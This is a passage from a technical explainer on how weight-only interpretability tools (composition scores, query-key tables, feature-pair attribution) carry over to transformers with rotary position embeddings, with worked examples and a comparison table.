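*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) writes out the 2021 scores for composition through queries, keys and values. In a rotary model, M_τ replaces W_QK in the score for keys:

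K-composition at offset τ = ‖M_τW_OV‖ / (‖M_τ‖ ‖W_OV‖)

Here M_τ belongs to the later head, W_OV belongs to the earlier one, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Composition through queries uses M_τᵀ instead of M_τ. The offset is the distance over which the later head attends, and the earlier head's attention distance doesn't matter.

How much the score varies with the offset depends on W_Q. Since M_τW_OV = W_QᵀR_τᵀ(W_KW_OV) and rotation preserves lengths, only W_Q can make the size of this product change. If W_Q stretches all the head's dimensions equally, the score is identical at every offset. Otherwise it stays within a factor κ of

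‖W_KW_OV‖ / (‖W_K‖ ‖W_OV‖)

where κ is the condition number of W_Q. The two heads from the earlier example, which both make a quarter turn per token and share the same M_0, illustrate both cases:

| Later head | Earlier head writes along | Offset 0 | Offset 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W_Q = W_K = I | Either axis | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| W_Q = diag(2, 1/2), W_K = diag(1/2, 2) | First axis | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Same | Second axis | 0.71 | 1.00 |

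At offset 0 the second head seems to depend equally on both earlier heads, but at offset 1 it depends almost entirely on one of them. Condition numbers can approach 1,000 in real models, so the factor κ gives only a weak guarantee, and a researcher has to compute the scores at several offsets to see how much they vary.

For a fully rotated head, one could also combine the offsets into a single number by averaging the squared sizes:

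√( Σ_j ‖W_{Q,j}‖²‖W_{K,j}W_OV‖² / Σ_j ‖W_{Q,j}‖²‖W_{K,j}‖² ) / ‖W_OV‖

Unlike an average of the matrices M_τ themselves, this keeps the fast blocks at full weight, because squared sizes can't cancel.

Another option is to compare subspaces instead of matrices, as *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) does. An earlier head's W_O determines the directions it can write to, and a later head's W_K determines the directions its keys can read. Rotation changes neither subspace, so comparing them doesn't require choosing an offset. But the comparison ignores how strongly the later head's queries use what its keys read.

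### Why the zero-offset product found the right head

Li computed K-composition scores with M_0 to check which earlier head supplies each induction head. In GPT-2 small, the known previous-token head (head 11 of layer 4) ranked first for all three induction heads tested, out of the 60, 60 and 72 heads in earlier layers. In Pythia-410m, the head with the highest previous-token score (head 2 of layer 5) ranked first out of 128, 160 and 176. Removing the sine part also damaged induction most when done in this head.

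GPT-2 has no rotation, so only the Pythia result tests whether the score carries over. It should in this case, because Pythia leaves three quarters of each head unrotated and an induction head has to recognise a match at any distance. Training should therefore favour unrotated dimensions or slow blocks for this match, as it did in the toy model of Franco and colleagues, and M_0 includes both at full strength.

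The K-composition score also rose at a plausible point in training. In checkpoints of Pythia-410m and Pythia-160m, the score between the eventual previous-token head and the induction heads was at baseline for the first half-billion tokens. It rose between one and four billion tokens, when previous-token attention and induction appeared.

But the test covers only three induction heads in one partly rotary model. Li didn't report the ranking for Llama-3-8B, which would be a harder test because it rotates every dimension. M_0 is also less likely to work for a later head that reads an earlier head's output only at a certain short distance, since such a head would depend on fast blocks.

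### Matching scores at other offsets

A composition score measures the size of a product but not its sign. If M_τ changes from I to −I, the score stays the same, even though a match that raised attention now lowers it. Only the product itself shows whether a head matches or avoids what an earlier head wrote.

Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, trained a small rotary model with two layers of one head each to continue repeated segments in sequences of 64 tokens. They measured how far the diagonal of W_QK(h₂)W_OV(h₁) stands out from the other entries. A strong positive diagonal means that the second head gives high scores to positions where the first head has copied a vector similar to the one at the position the second head is attending from. The diagonal abruptly began to stand out at around step 2,000, just as the model learned to copy segments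 unlike those in its training data.

Their main analysis uses M_0, but they repeated the measurement with M_5, M_10, M_15 and M_20 and found similar results. Most work with M_0 lacks such a direct check. The check is fairly easy to pass, though, because 23 of the head's 32 blocks have still made less than a quarter turn at offset 20, so their cosine parts keep the sign they have in M_0. In the sequences they used, the token to copy is also about 25 positions back on average, beyond the largest offset tested.

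Song and colleagues also studied pretrained models, including Llama, Mistral and Gemma. They stacked the query-key matrices of several induction heads and took the main key-side singular directions, which gave a subspace with about a twentieth of the residual stream's dimensions (slightly more in GPT-2). They then edited a quarter of all heads. Accuracy at continuing a repeated sequence fell mildly when these heads could read only this subspace, and collapsed when they could read everything except it.

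The edit replaces M_τ with M_τVVᵀ, where the columns of V span the subspace, so it is equivalent to changing W_K alone and is the same at every offset. The result is good evidence that the key directions found at offset zero matter at real distances, but it doesn't show that M_0 pairs them with the right query directions.

### Truncating heads with the zero-offset product

In *SVD-Attention*, Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that M_0 can be used in rotary models because a head reads the same subspaces of the stream at every offset. Within these subspaces, however, the offset can change which directions matter most, as it did in the composition example.

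Sanyal and colleagues tested the idea by reducing the number of dimensions in the queries and keys of Llama-2-7B. They multiplied each singular value of M_0 by a measure of how much real tokens vary along the corresponding direction, then dropped the directions with the lowest products. Truncating layers 8 to 11, which the method had identified as redundant, raised perplexity from 5.47 to 5.58, while truncating layers 4 to 7, which it had not, raised perplexity to 8.11. They argue that if rotation had invalidated the method, truncation would have damaged both groups of layers.

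As they describe the procedure, the new W_Q and W_K use the singular directions as the head's dimensions, and the model then applies its usual rotation to them. This change of basis generally mixes the frequency blocks, so even if they dropped no directions, M_0 would stay the same but the other members of the offset family would change. Some of the damage in layers 4 to 7 could therefore come from the altered rotation. Projecting W_Q and W_K onto the chosen stream directions, while keeping the head's original dimensions, would avoid this problem.

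The measure of variation is also risky for heads that attend to a fixed offset, because their queries and keys are nearly the same for every token. A previous-token head mostly applies a preference for certain distances, and Sanyal and colleagues accept that dropping a constant direction can remove such a preference.

### Attributing scores to pairs of features

Single tokens are a poor description of what heads in later layers read, so many researchers use features instead. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, train sparse autoencoders on the residual stream and write each stream vector as a sum of features, plus a bias and an error. Multiplying out the attention score then gives one term for every pair of a query-side and a key-side component. For features with directions f_i and f_k and activations a_i and a_k, the term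 is

a_ia_k f_iᵀW_QKf_k

They applied this to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", which the model correctly follows with "Sally". The heads responsible attended to "Sally" partly because of a key-side feature for names of aunts and uncles. Suppressing this feature in those heads' key input made the model predict generic aunt names instead. An earlier step relied on matching query features for first names with key features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.".

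The formula is for standard attention. Kamath and colleagues note that rotary embeddings change the linear maps according to position, so scores also depend on positional information that isn't in the stream. They say that the basic approach extends to rotary models but don't write out the extension. With the offset family it is short:

a_ia_k f_iᵀM_τf_k = a_ia_k Σ_j A_j cos(τθ_j + φ_j)

Here A_j is |W_{Q,j}f_i||W_{K,j}f_k|, and φ_j is the angle from the key pair to the query pair before rotation. Terms involving the bias or the error change in the same way. Apart from the activations, this is the kind of curve that Bushnaq and colleagues plotted with their Static Interaction Strength, except that theirs was for weight subcomponents and this one is for features.

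The correction can matter even for neighbouring tokens. Suppose a first-name feature and a title feature interact only through a block that turns one radian per token, with A = 4, φ = −1 and both activations equal to 1. The pair adds 4.00 to the score when the title comes immediately before the name, but −1.66 when it is three tokens back. Using M_0 would give 2.16 in both cases. Kamath and colleagues note that if a text contains several titles and names, each name should attend to the most recent title, but they leave the role of position to future work.

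They also found heads that check whether two things fit together, such as "banana" and "yellow". The eigenvalues of W_QK were mostly positive in heads that attend when the two fit together and mostly negative in heads that attend when they don't. A rotary head could look like either type, depending on the offset used to compute the eigenvalues.

### Obstacles that rotation doesn't cause

A weight-only analysis of a rotary model also has every problem that such an analysis had with older models. One is the normalisation step before each layer, which Kamath and colleagues replace with a linear approximation for each prompt.

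QK-norm rescales each key by its length, which depends on everything in the token's stream vector, so the weights alone do not determine how much one pair of features adds to the score. If the model normalises before rotating, the offset between positions adds no further difficulty, and any learned gains fold into W_Q and W_K.

Competition between tokens in the softmax is another obstacle. Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms for every position, including negative terms, but have no automatic way to find which terms prevented a head from attending elsewhere.

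Finally, large weights may do nothing useful. A model represents more features than its residual stream has dimensions, so unrelated features overlap and acquire accidental connections. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) demonstrates this in a one-layer transformer with added sinusoidal positions and no rotation. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" favours "utions" as the next token, which only makes the model's predictions worse because "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text.

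They expanded the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. Removing the 70 percent with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01 nats. A connection's size poorly predicted its usefulness, and measuring its effect required running the model on text.

*Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* found the same excess on the QK side of GPT-2 small, which isn't a rotary model. In the three layers studied, the method could discard more than 99.9 percent of the possible feature pairs and still reproduce the attention patterns well. According to the post, the raw weight of a pair can mislead because the features may be weak in real text or may never occur together. In a rotary model, it can also mislead because the features may occur together but rarely at the distances where their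 match is strong. A search for the pairs that matter would therefore have to account for distance.

### The tools side by side

The first four rows assume that the model doesn't rotate its values.

| Weight-only tool | What to compute in a rotary model | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| OV token table | W_UW_OVW_E | Unchanged |
| Copying test | Eigenvalues of the OV table | Unchanged |
| Composition through values | W_OV(h₂)W_OV(h₁) | Unchanged |
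| Overlap of one head's outputs with another's key inputs | Subspaces of W_O and W_K | Unchanged |
| QK token table | W_EᵀM_τW_E | Per offset |
| Composition through keys or queries | M_τW_OV or M_τᵀW_OV | Per offset; M_0 gave the right ranking in Pythia-410m |
| Feature-pair attribution | f_iᵀM_τf_k | Per offset |
| Singular vectors of the query-key matrix | Decomposition of M_τ, or of M_0 with position-dependent inputs | Per offset, or with directions that depend on position |
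| Matching test from QK eigenvalues | Eigenvalues of M_τ | Fails as a single verdict on a head, because the signs can reverse |
| One query-key matrix for all distances | No exact equivalent | Fails, except as an approximation for heads that use slow or unrotated dimensions |
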